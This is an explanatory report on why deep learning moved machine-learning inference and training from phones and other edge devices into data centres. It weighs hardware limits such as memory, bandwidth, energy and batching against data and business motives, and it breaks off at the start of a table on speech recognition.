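# Why deep learning moved machine learning into data centres, and what the move cost in communication, security and privacy

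## Devices, data centres and the usual account of the shift

Machine learning means building a program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Deep learning is the branch that uses neural networks with many layers, and since about 2012 it has provided the leading methods for recognising speech and images and for handling text. Over the same years, much of the computing for these tasks moved to data centres, along with the recordings, photographs and messages that people's devices collect. Researchers disagree about why this happened and what, if anything, should change.

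### Edge devices and data centres

An edge device is a machine at the user's end of the network, such as a phone, laptop, camera, smart speaker or sensor. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning in the Era of Edge Computing*, include anything that can sense, compute and communicate, so drones, self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners also count. Dhar, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *On-Device Machine Learning*, instead ask whether the owner can easily add computing power, memory or energy. By this test a laptop is an edge device but a desktop workstation is not, because the workstation's owner can open the case and add another processor. The obstacle may be cost rather than space. In their example, a washing machine has room for a graphics chip, but the chip would make the machine far too expensive.

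A data centre is a building full of networked servers, and "the cloud" means computing in such buildings that customers reach over the internet. An operator can add capacity by adding servers, so money is nearly the only limit. Computing can also happen between the user's device and the cloud. *Navigating the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Belcastro, Marozzo and colleagues, 2025) lists servers inside a factory or stadium, small facilities at mobile phone towers, and regional centres hundreds of kilometres away. It puts the large cloud data centres more than 1,000 kilometres from the user, with a delay above 20 milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond on the device itself.

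Much of the literature calls these intermediate servers "edge" too, which causes confusion. Wang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Edge Computing and Deep Learning*, therefore reserve the name "end devices" for phones, vehicles and sensors. These machines hold the raw data first, meaning the recording, image, text or sensor reading itself rather than something a program has computed from it.

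### Training, inference and what limits them

A neural network is a long calculation that depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The developer runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. Inference uses the finished network to answer one request, such as naming the object in a photograph. The parameters stay fixed during inference, so a single request takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for training, but requests continue for as long as people use the service.

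Whether a machine can do either job depends largely on its memory, calculation speed and memory bandwidth. The number of parameters sets how much memory a model needs. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a LLaMA model, one of Meta's language models, with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the parameters alone take up about 140 gigabytes. Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, would cut this to 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

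A chip's arithmetic speed is measured in operations per second. A given image network needs a fixed number of additions and multiplications per image, and dividing that number by the chip's speed gives the shortest time the chip could take. VGG-16, an image-recognition network, needs 15.3 billion operations per image, according to Zhang and colleagues. A chip that performs 15.3 billion operations per second would therefore take at least one second per image, and it would need to be at least 15 times as fast to keep up with video at 15 frames per second. A network with fewer parameters can need more operations. AlexNet, which brought deep learning to prominence in image recognition in 2012, has 61 million parameters and needs 0.7 billion operations per image, while the later GoogLeNet has 6.9 million parameters and needs 1.6 billion. A model small enough to fit in a phone's memory can therefore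 still run too slowly on the phone.

Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory per second, matters because the processor has to fetch a parameter from memory before using it. Dhar and colleagues count three memory reads and one write for a single multiply-and-add step, which can consume orders of magnitude more energy if these go to a separate memory chip. Bandwidth is most limiting for language models, which produce an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and normally read all their parameters again for each token. A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 gigabytes, so a chip that reads 30 gigabytes per second can produce at most 20 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arithmetic.

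### A face detector on a handheld computer

Machine learning ran on small devices before deep learning. For example, *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector for upright, forward-facing faces in grey-scale images. The detector moves a window, 24 by 24 pixels at its smallest, across the image at many scales and classifies each window as face or not face.

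It does so with very simple features, each of which is the total brightness of one rectangle in the window minus that of a neighbouring one. One of the most useful compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, since the eyes are usually darker. To compute these totals quickly, the program first builds a table, the "integral image", in which each entry holds the sum of all the pixels above and to the left of one point in the image. The total for any rectangle is then the entry at its bottom right corner, minus the top right, minus the bottom left, plus the top left. This takes four look-ups whatever the rectangle's size.

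A window allows more than 180,000 such features, far too many to compute. Viola and Jones selected a few thousand with a learning method called AdaBoost. In each round, AdaBoost tries every feature on its own, keeps the one with the lowest weighted error, and gives more weight to the examples that this feature got wrong, so that the next round concentrates on them.

Viola and Jones saved the most computation by arranging the features in a cascade of 38 stages and dropping a window as soon as it failed one. The later journal article, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), describes a first stage that has only two features and takes about 60 processor instructions. This stage rejects about half of the windows without a face and keeps nearly all of those with one. Almost every window in an ordinary photograph contains no face, so the detector rejects most windows early. The 2001 detector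 has about 6,000 features in total, but on a standard test set it computed an average of ten per window.

On that test set, which has 130 images containing 507 faces, the detector found 91.4% of the faces at a setting that produced 50 false detections. It processed 15 frames per second on an ordinary 700 MHz desktop computer. Viola and Jones also ran it on a Compaq iPaq, a handheld computer whose low-power processor had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, where it processed two frames per second. The detector ran entirely on the handheld, so images did not need to leave the device.

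Even if each feature requires ten stored numbers, the entire detector needs only about 60,000, while the deep network AlexNet has about a thousand times as many parameters. But AlexNet also does more, since it sorts photographs into a thousand categories, while the detector recognises only one kind of object from one angle.

Training the detector took weeks on a single workstation, although Viola and Jones later cut this to about a day by spreading the work over several machines. The 4,916 example faces came from a random crawl of the web. So the handheld ran a finished model, and both the training and the collection of examples happened elsewhere.

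### The usual account

Surveys of the field give much the same account of the shift. Deep networks were much more accurate than earlier methods, but they were designed for accuracy with little thought to memory or arithmetic, and edge devices could not run them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard practice was therefore to upload sensor data directly to the cloud, where servers had the resources to run the models. Sattler, Wiegand and Samek (2020), in *Trends and Advancements in Deep Neural Network Communication*, call this arrangement "Bring the data to the model" and describe it as dominant throughout the previous decade. Chen and colleagues likewise explain that recent language model services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run in cloud data centres because they need so much computing power and memory.

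The surveys then describe the drawbacks of this arrangement, of which communication is the most obvious. Uploading data uses network capacity, and Sattler and colleagues point out that it can take more time and energy than processing the data, since a single medical imaging record may run to hundreds of megabytes. Wang, Han and colleagues add that latency is hard to guarantee and that the service fails when the connection fails.

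Sending data to a server also creates the risk of a breach. Dhar and colleagues note that an eavesdropper may capture the data on the way, and that the operator usually stores them on the server indefinitely, which leaves them open to unauthorised access. Sattler and colleagues call the central store a "single point of failure".

Users can lose privacy even when a data centre is perfectly secure, although the surveys often don't separate privacy from security. Once raw data are on a company's servers, the company itself can read them, keep them or use them for something else, and Sattler and colleagues observe that users have little means of knowing which.

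Cloud models also have advantages over on-device models. According to *Empowering Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), they are easier to maintain, because the operator updates one central copy, and the operator can add resources as demand rises.

Most of the people who give this account work on edge computing. They usually state it in a paragraph or two of an introduction, as the reason for the techniques they go on to describe, without testing it as history. The account may still be right, but agreement among many surveys is weaker evidence than it seems if each survey repeats earlier ones.

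The shift to data centres mainly involved inference, for tasks whose models no longer ran on the user's machine. Large-scale training rarely ran on phones at any time. Zhang and colleagues describe the common practice as training on powerful machines that also hold the training data, and Dhar and colleagues call training in the cloud with inference on the device the "predominant paradigm". *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), for example, describes a "traditional centralised paradigm" in which edge devices send all their data to remote servers. Combined with the usual talk of a "shift", this description can wrongly suggest that machine learning as a whole once ran on devices.

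The sources of training data changed as well. Viola and Jones took their faces from public web pages, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon collected enormous amounts of data from their own users. *The Cost of Training Machine Learning Models over Distributed Data Sources* (2022) notes that training in a data centre requires moving the data there from where they originate.

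Uploading data for inference affects the user differently from uploading it for training. An operator can delete a photograph as soon as the server has identified what is in it, but has to keep training data at least until training ends. A phone that does all its own inference may still upload data for training. Dhar and colleagues describe an arrangement in which devices upload the data they collect, and the cloud trains a model on the combined data and sends the finished model back to the devices.

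### Four positions

Two of the positions in this debate concern the cause of the move. Technical surveys mostly hold that size forced it, because the models did not fit on devices and the work had to go to data centres. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) states the principle that a model's demands for memory, computing and energy decide whether it can run at the edge. Google's 2013 projection of the computing that speech recognition would require is part of the same argument.

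The rival explanation is that machine learning moved to servers for data and business reasons. Meredith Whittaker, of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the advances of the 2010s came mainly from data and computing power that a few large companies already controlled, not from scientific breakthroughs. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that Whittaker co-founded, develops the argument in *Artificial Power*, which says the preference for ever larger models closely fits those companies' incentives. Its *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing, and so profit when other developers depend on it. On this view, model size is partly a result of the companies' choices, so it cannot be an independent cause of the move.

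The other two positions concern the remedy. Apple holds that servers can be made private. Its *Private Cloud Compute*, introduced in 2024, sends requests that are too demanding for the device to servers designed so that nobody but the user, not even Apple, can read the data. Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would extend the system to Google's data centres.

Sattler and colleagues argue that the work can return to devices, and reverse their earlier slogan to "Bring the model to the data." Zhang and colleagues expected in 2020 that most edge devices would soon run deep learning themselves. Chen and colleagues are more guarded. They list language models small enough for phones, but note that these usually perform worse than the best cloud models, and they favour dividing the work between devices, nearby servers and the cloud.

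A person can hold more than one of these positions. Zhang and colleagues believe that the size of models forced the work off devices and into data centres, and that better chips and smaller models will bring it back to devices. Apple runs what it can on the device and sends the rest to its servers.

The two explanations differ on what companies did, or would do, when a model was small enough to run on the device. If inference moved to data centres because models were too large, it should stay on devices wherever the model fits and return to them as models shrink. If it moved for data and business reasons, uploading should continue even where nothing technical requires it. The growth of neural networks also cannot explain why a service moved to servers if it already ran there before deep learning, as speech recognition did.

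The remedies raise different questions. For protected servers, the question is whether users can check an operator's promise or have to trust it. For devices, the questions are whether a model that fits on a phone is good enough at the tasks people now expect, and how much battery it uses.

Two warnings about security conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. Sattler and colleagues worry about users' data and see danger in keeping everyone's in one place. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) worry chiefly about theft of the model, and warn in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that devices are easier to steal and tamper with than well-defended data centres.

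## The view that model size left no choice

People who think model size forced machine learning into data centres can support most of their argument with arithmetic. A phone is limited in how many parameters it can hold, how fast it can read them and how much energy it can spend running the model. The published specifications of phones and servers are enough to estimate how large a model each can run.

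### What fits in a phone's memory

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 350 gigabytes (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). Quantising them to 4 bits would cut this to 87.5 gigabytes.

No phone comes close to either number. The iPhone 18 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026, has 12 gigabytes of memory, no more than its predecessor, and an industry-wide shortage of memory chips has led Apple to raise prices (MacRumors, 2026). Qualcomm's chip for expensive Android phones supports at most 24 gigabytes (*Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief*). *Lever* (2026), a paper on running language models on smartphones, points out that the operating system, background services and open apps also need some of a phone's memory. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter takes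 up 3.5 gigabytes and fits, but the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model does not fit even at 4 bits.

A language model also needs working memory while it runs. It keeps intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far to avoid recomputing them, and this store (the "key-value cache") grows as the conversation gets longer. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000. A long enough document could therefore fill a phone's memory even if the model were small.

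A phone could instead keep the parameters in flash storage, which is much larger than its memory, and load them as needed. But *Lever* puts flash read speed at about 5 gigabytes per second. At that speed, GPT-3 at 4 bits per parameter would take 17.5 seconds per token, and a 100-token answer would take about half an hour.

Like a phone, a single server chip can't hold GPT-3. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs at least five H100s. The operator divides the parameters among several chips joined by very fast links, but a phone's owner can't add chips.

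### How fast a phone can generate text

A language model's speed for one user cannot exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes it reads per token. A model with 7 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each reads 3.5 gigabytes per token, so a phone with a memory bandwidth of 60 gigabytes per second can produce at most about 17 tokens per second.

The limit is somewhat higher on current phones. Patel and Singh use 77 gigabytes per second for a flagship phone, which raises the limit to 22 tokens per second. Apple (2026) advertises 50% more memory bandwidth for the iPhone 18 Pro's chip than for the previous one, but doesn't give the bandwidth itself. According to Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine*, this matches leaks about a wider connection between chip and memory, 96 bits instead of 64. If the previous chip read about 77 gigabytes per second, the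 new one reads about 115, and the limit for the same model becomes 33 tokens per second.

Servers are on another scale. Patel and Singh apply the same formula to several chips, and these are their upper limits in tokens per second for a single user:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 70 billion parameters, 16 bits | 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 8 billion parameters, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
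| Flagship phone | 77 | does not fit | does not fit | 19 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4,800 | 34 | 137 | 1,200 |
| Google Ironwood | 7,370 | 53 | 211 | 1,843 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,000 | 57 | 229 | 2,000 |

The B200 has about 100 times the phone's bandwidth, and Nvidia has already announced its successor. Both kinds of machine run slower than these limits, partly because the chip also has to read the key-value cache. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 makes every chip four times as fast by this measure, a gain about equal to Nvidia's bandwidth increase over two generations of hardware.

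The formula counts the bytes a model reads per token, which may be fewer than the bytes it stores. A "mixture-of-experts" model divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up about 23 gigabytes and read about 6.5 gigabytes per token. This design eases the speed limit but not the memory limit. *The Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 is a giant upgrade* (Simons, 2026) reports that Qualcomm's newest top chip supports such models up to 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits, a model of that size would need 15 gigabytes, more than the memory of an iPhone 18 Pro.

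Whether 17 tokens per second is too slow depends on the task. It is faster than most people read, so it is enough for a short answer. However, many recent models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which Ma and Patterson (2026) list among the trends that make inference harder in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. At 17 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take about five minutes. With the bandwidth of a B200, the same model could generate them in a little over two seconds.

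### Energy and heat

Reading memory also uses most of the energy, as Han and colleagues argued in 2015 in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. On chips of that period, adding two 32-bit numbers took 0.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one from a separate memory chip took 640, about 700 times as much. They calculated that a network with a billion connections, running 20 times a second, would use 12.8 watts on memory reads alone, which is more than a phone can sustain.

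A processor can avoid much of this overhead if the parameters fit in the small, fast memory on the chip, but most models are too large. *The Future of Consumer Edge-AI Computing* (Laskaridis, Venieris and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of TinyBERT, a language model that researchers had already shrunk for small devices. TinyBERT takes up 255 megabytes at full precision, while the Edge TPU, Google's chip for such devices, has 8 megabytes of fast memory. Laskaridis and colleagues, who worked at Samsung, concluded that a mobile processor fast enough for such models would still drain the battery too quickly.

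That conclusion depends on how much people use the model. At the 2015 figure of 160 picojoules per byte, the 7-billion-parameter model would use 0.56 joules on memory reads for each token, or 280 joules for an answer of 500 tokens. A phone battery of 15 watt-hours holds 54,000 joules, enough for nearly 200 such answers, and a current phone could supply more because memory has become more efficient since 2015. Battery life is therefore a weak objection to answering a few questions a day. It is a much stronger objection to an assistant that runs constantly, because at 17 tokens per second the memory reads would draw 9.5 watts and empty the battery in about an hour and a half.

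A phone would overheat before then. Patel and Singh put the power budget of a phone or laptop at one to ten watts, while a data-centre chip uses hundreds. A phone also has no active cooling, and its operating system slows the processor down when it gets too hot.

Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, using a model of 1.5 billion parameters at 4 bits. Each device wrote the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between essays. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its peak speed within three essays and settled near 24 tokens per second. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% over the 20 essays and settled near 10. The model is about 0.75 gigabytes, so memory bandwidth of 60 gigabytes per second would allow 80 tokens per second. For a model this small, heat and software limit a phone's speed more than memory bandwidth does.

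Twenty essays in a row is an unusually hard test, and both phones date from 2024. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) often reports 20 to 70 tokens per second for small and medium models on phones that were kept cool. Apple says a larger cooling plate in the iPhone 18 Pro improves sustained performance by up to 40%. Better cooling lets a phone run closer to its limits for longer, but the heat still has to leave through a case that someone is holding.

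### Why a server is cheaper per request

A server also has the advantage of having many users. If 32 people are waiting for answers from the same model, the chip can read each parameter from memory once and use it for all 32 before reading the next. This technique, called batching, spreads the most demanding step, the memory read, over all the requests.

At 16 bits each, the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 take up 140 gigabytes, and Patel and Singh put the key-value cache of a 4,000-token conversation at 1.3 gigabytes. To serve one user, the chip reads 141.3 gigabytes per token. To serve 32 users at once, it reads the parameters once and 32 separate caches, 181.6 gigabytes in all, and produces 32 tokens. That is 5.7 gigabytes per token, about 25 times less.

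If bandwidth were the only limit, a B200 could produce 57 tokens per second for a single user, or 44 for each of 32 users, about 1,400 in total. Sharing the chip makes each person wait slightly longer, but the cost per token falls to a small fraction of what it is for one user.

Batching helps less with long conversations because users cannot share their caches. At 128,000 tokens, each user's cache reaches 42.9 gigabytes, so a batch of 32 reduces the data read per token by a factor of about four, not 25.

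A phone has one user, so it rarely has other requests to combine. But it gets a similar benefit while it reads a prompt, because it has all the words in advance and can use each parameter for many of them at once. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* measured 1,464 tokens per second for this step with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a OnePlus 15. Writing the answer is slow because each token depends on the one before it.

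Servers also spend less time idle. A phone's processor may run a language model for a few minutes a day, while a chip in a data centre can process many people's requests throughout the day.

### Google's projection and the Tensor Processing Unit

The best-known evidence that deep learning strained even large companies comes from Google. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006, but decided against them because the few programs that could use them could run on spare capacity practically for free.

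In 2013 Google projected that it would have to double the computing in its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and deep neural networks recognised the speech. Doubling it with ordinary processors would have been very expensive. Jouppi (2017), in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*, dates the start of this concern earlier, to around 2011, when Google began to use deep learning in more of its products.

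Google bought graphics processors for training and designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, for inference, aiming for ten times the performance of a graphics processor at the same cost. The company designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months, and has used it in its data centres since 2015.

The TPU specialises in multiplying large tables of numbers very quickly. It has a 256 by 256 grid of 65,536 small units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most processors at the time worked with 16 or 32 bits, and an 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit one. The grid also reduces memory reads. Inputs enter from the left and parameters from the top, and each unit passes the inputs to its neighbour so that the chip doesn't have to fetch them again. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi,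 Young and colleagues, 2018) explains that even reading the large memory on the chip takes much more power than the arithmetic.

On Google's own workload, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the server processors and graphics processors of the time, and it did 30 to 80 times as much computing per watt. It processed requests in batches of 8 to 200, depending on the application. Google had to limit the batch size because people were waiting for the answers. Memory bandwidth already held back four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues tested, and they estimated that the faster memory of a contemporary graphics card would have tripled the chip's speed.

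The projection is good evidence that deep learning made inference expensive, but weaker evidence that phones could not have done the work. Google recognised speech on its servers before it adopted deep learning, and the projection was based on the assumption that it would continue to do so. The engineers were choosing between kinds of server chip, and Jouppi and colleagues compare the TPU only with other server hardware.

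The six applications had between 5 million and 100 million parameters each. At 8 bits per parameter that is 5 to 100 megabytes, which a phone of 2015 could store. Memory therefore did not rule out running them on phones, though arithmetic speed and battery life may have. Other parts of the workload, such as ranking search results, would have made little sense on a phone because the web pages to rank were in the data centre.

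Cost could also have pushed Google in the other direction, towards handling voice queries on phones, because it would not have needed to buy servers for those queries.

### Training

When deep learning took off, one person's computer could handle the training. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet in 2012 on two graphics cards made for video games, each with 3 gigabytes of memory. The network was too large for one card, so they put half on each, and training on 1.2 million images took five to six days.

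In 2012, Le and colleagues at Google trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images from YouTube videos (*Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*). Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. A year later, Coates and colleagues showed in *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems* that three machines with graphics cards could train a network of that size in a couple of days. So the 2012 experiment needed a cluster partly because it used ordinary processors.

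Developers used better hardware to train larger models, so training did not stay small for long. Training ResNet-50, a leading image network of 2015, took about 10^18 operations, or 14 days on one graphics processor (Wu, 2019, *Efficient Deep Neural Networks*). Patel and Singh give 3.1 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, about 300,000 times as many, and estimate 6.3 × 10^24 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Public estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI has not confirmed, are around 10^25. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these figures, calculated in 2024 that the computation used to train the most demanding models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

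The AI processor in the iPhone 16 Pro would take about 280 years to train GPT-3, even at its rated speed of 35 trillion operations per second. That rating is for simpler arithmetic than training normally uses.

Training also needs much more memory than inference. To work out how to change each parameter, the computer must keep the intermediate results of every layer until it has compared the output with the right answer. Laskaridis and colleagues report that training SmallBERT, a compact language model, on a device can take more than 8 gigabytes, 16 times as much as running it.

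The technical case for training the largest models in data centres is very strong. A million phones at their rated speed would together have enough computing power to do the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in two and a half hours, but none of them could hold the model. Machines that train one model together also have to exchange results constantly, and chips in the same building can do this over links far faster than any mobile connection.

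A model's size doesn't mean that its training data has to come from people's devices. Wu's examples of large training sets include ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images and 40 gigabytes of text for OpenAI's GPT-2, both taken from the web, and 29 million games that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against itself. Developers of speech recognition do need recordings of people speaking, but the size of the model doesn't determine whether they pay volunteers for these or keep what their customers say.

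### How far the case reaches for inference

For inference, the argument gets stronger as models get larger. Nobody can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on a phone at a useful speed, and Patel and Singh expect the most capable models to stay in data centres for the foreseeable future. Anyone who wants answers from such a model has to send it their questions. When Amazon withdrew local speech processing from some Echo speakers in 2025, it said it needed the processing power of its cloud.

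The argument is weaker if a smaller model would be good enough. Wu explains that networks grew because larger ones were more accurate. AlexNet picked the right label for 58% of images on a standard test, while VGG-16, with more than twice as many parameters, reached 71%. Developers therefore tended to use the largest model their hardware allowed. But Wu disputes that accuracy requires such large networks. SqueezeDet, which Wu designed to find cars and pedestrians in images, was as accurate as earlier networks, had 30 times fewer parameters and ran 20 times as fast. Early deep networks were large partly because developers had powerful servers and little reason to economise.

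The argument has also weakened over time. VGG-16 takes up 552 megabytes, and Wu wrote in 2019 that mobile models typically had to stay under 5 megabytes. By 2026, according to Patel and Singh, flagship phones could run language models of about 4 billion parameters, which take up 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. They attribute this more to better small models than to better chips. Hardware has improved too, and a flagship phone now reads its memory more than twice as fast as the first TPU, which read at 34 gigabytes per second. An application that needed a data centre in 2015 may not need one now. If it doesn't, the limits of 2015 no longer explain why its operator would still upload the data.

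Batching makes a server's computing cheap, but the operator still has to pay for it, while the customer has already bought the phone and pays for its electricity. Apple, for example, sets daily limits on the features that depend on its servers and plans to charge for additional use. A company that wanted only to minimise its computing bill would run a model on the phone whenever the model fitted there.

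## The view that data and business reasons drew the work to servers

If a company runs a model on servers despite the extra cost, even though the model fits on a phone, it probably gains something else from the servers. People who hold this view point to the data that arrive with each request, which can improve the next model, and to the control a company keeps over a model it never distributes. Engineers give the more practical reason that a company can update its own servers far more easily than thousands of kinds of phone.

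### What a company gains from keeping the model

In an interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Star as *AI relies on mass surveillance, warns Signal boss* (2024), Whittaker traced the "huge amounts of data" behind AI to a mass-surveillance business model that developed in the United States in the 1990s. Companies offered free services, recorded what people did with them and sold advertising aimed at those people. When deep learning began to reward large data sets, the firms that had succeeded in this business already had the data and the servers. Whittaker, who worked at Google for 13 years, told TIME that these resources let such firms "repackage data-centric, compute-centric technologies as 'intelligence'" and enter any market they want.

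On this account, large models were partly a consequence of large data centres. In a primer on computing power, the AI Now Institute says researchers long ignored neural networks, and that interest surged only once the networks could be combined with data scraped from the web, the largest firms' computers and the incentives of commercial surveillance. The primer uses the researcher Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it suits the hardware and software available at the time. Firms that have already paid for data centres get the best return on them if AI models stay large, so they have reason to keep the models large.

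Kak and Myers West (2023), in *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, say these firms have a "data advantage". The firms that collect the most data on people's behaviour have an edge in building consumer products, and they buy other companies partly to collect more. They can also use data against rivals, as when Microsoft threatened in 2023 to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers who were developing possible competitors to GPT-4.

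A service that runs on servers adds to this advantage automatically, because the recording or photograph has to reach the company for the service to work. If the phone did the work, the company would have to upload the data as an extra step and give users a reason for it. But a phone could still recognise speech by itself and upload the recording afterwards. Wanting data therefore explains why a company wants uploads, and only indirectly why it would pay to run the model as well.

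Secrecy is a more direct reason to run the model on a server. If a company ships the model inside an app, a competitor can extract it from a customer's phone, whereas a server sends out only answers. A competitor can still collect the answers and train a new model to imitate them, though this takes far more work than copying a file. In *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the AI Now Institute repeats a widespread belief that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a model partly in this way from OpenAI's o1.

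A company can also charge for each use of a model on its servers. *Meredith Whittaker, Winner of 2024 Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024) quotes a speech in which Whittaker said that only a handful of American and Chinese firms can build and deploy large-scale AI from start to finish. She said that everyone else licenses these firms' infrastructure, and struggles without a cloud service through which to sell AI or a platform with billions of users to build it into. Kak and Myers West call AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because the start-ups rent servers from companies they might hope to compete with.

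The AI Now Institute reported in 2025 that Microsoft was due 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and that OpenAI also spent more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services. Every ChatGPT answer has a computing cost, and customers' payments for it go back to the cloud company. Inference is a substantial part of this business. The institute's primer cites one large cloud provider's estimate that its corporate customers spent 4 to 4.5% of their computing budgets on inference and 3 to 4.5% on training.

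This is good evidence of who profits from AI in data centres, but weaker evidence of why any particular service moved there, because a company can profit from an arrangement it adopted for other reasons. The AI Now Institute also holds that cloud companies win if computing stays scarce, because they control the supply, and win if models become more efficient, because their costs fall and demand grows. If they profit in both cases, we can't tell from their profits which one they were trying to bring about.

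The institute's remarks about Apple are easier to test. Apple earns its money from devices, and would gain if the most powerful models needed little enough computation to run on them. If business reasons determine where the work happens, Apple should keep more of it on the phone than companies that sell advertising or cloud computing do.

### One server platform or two thousand kinds of phone

Facebook's engineers, unlike Apple's, had to support a wide range of chips. *Machine Learning at Facebook* (2019), by Carole-Jean Wu (not the Wu who designed SqueezeDet), Brooks and colleagues, surveyed the phones and tablets that ran the company's apps. Facebook had put its neural network software on more than a billion devices, of more than ten thousand models, with over two thousand different processor chips. The most common chip was in less than 4% of the devices, and the 50 most common together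 were in only 65%.

In 72% of the phones, the main processor cores also followed designs more than six years old. The slowest phones could do fewer than ten billion operations per second and the fastest a few hundred billion, while a server processor could do several trillion. Graphics chips speed up neural networks in data centres, but they helped little on phones, because the median Android phone's graphics chip was no faster than its main processor. The software for using graphics chips was also unreliable. On 1% of devices, the app crashed when it tried to load one of the standard graphics-chip libraries.

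A company that runs a model on its own servers avoids all this, because it chooses the hardware, tests the model on that hardware and replaces the model for everyone at once. Wu and colleagues report that taking an idea to a finished product on phones took weeks, roughly ten times as long as in the cloud.

This reason differs from the argument about size because it would hold for a small model as well as a large one, but the two reinforce each other. A developer who wants a feature to work for everybody has to fit the model to the slowest phone in common use. A model that would run well on the newest iPhone may go to a server because it would not run on a five-year-old budget phone.

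The difficulty is smaller when the hardware is uniform. Apple's phones used little more than a dozen different chips, and their graphics chips were three to four times as fast as the main processor, so Facebook did run several models on them. Facebook had the most control over its Oculus virtual-reality headsets, which have to track the wearer's hands, face and body 30 to 60 times a second, with all the processing on the headset. It tested five networks for them on a signal processor, a separate low-power part of the chip, where they ran on average 1.9 times as fast as on the main processor. Of the phones with Qualcomm chips that ran Facebook's apps, only 5% had a signal processor suited to such work.

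Wu and colleagues report that Facebook still trained every model in its data centres but wanted to move inference onto phones. This would make responses faster, reduce dependence on the network, and support features such as Instagram effects that have to run while the camera is on. Facebook depended on advertising, so if wanting data were enough to keep inference on servers, it should have been among the last companies to want this move. However, Facebook lost little data by moving inference, because phones mostly handled images and video, and Facebook receives a photograph anyway when the user posts it.

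### Speech recognition

Other kinds of computing also moved to servers. In *Warehouse-Scale Computing*, Barroso describes how companies increasingly offered applications as internet services run from data centres instead of as programs on a personal computer. Faster connections made this possible, and the limited processors in phones encouraged it. Google's voice search was one of these services. Google researchers published a case study of it in 2010, two years before they described using deep networks in the server-based recogniser.

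By 2013, Google's voice search and Apple's assistant Siri both sent speech to a server. Lei, Senior and colleagues at Google call this dependence a major limitation in *Accurate and Compact Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition on Mobile Devices* (2013), because mobile connections are often slow and sometimes unavailable. They built a dictation system that ran entirely on a phone.

A recogniser of this type has an acoustic model and a language model. Every hundredth of a second, the acoustic model takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound, together with its neighbours, and estimates the probability that the speaker was making each of a few thousand possible sounds. The language model holds the probabilities of short sequences of words. A search program combines the two to find the most probable sentence. The acoustic model in older systems was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each sound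 with a large set of bell curves.

Lei and colleagues replaced the older model on the phone with a deep network of 2.7 million parameters at 8 bits each, which cut the acoustic model from 14 megabytes to 3.7. They saved more by compressing the language model, from 29 megabytes to 10.7. The whole system shrank from 46 megabytes to 17, and its errors fell from 20.7% of words to 15.2%. They tested both versions on 20,000 recordings of people dictating into their phones, and compared them with server systems:

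| System | Acoustic model | Language model | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
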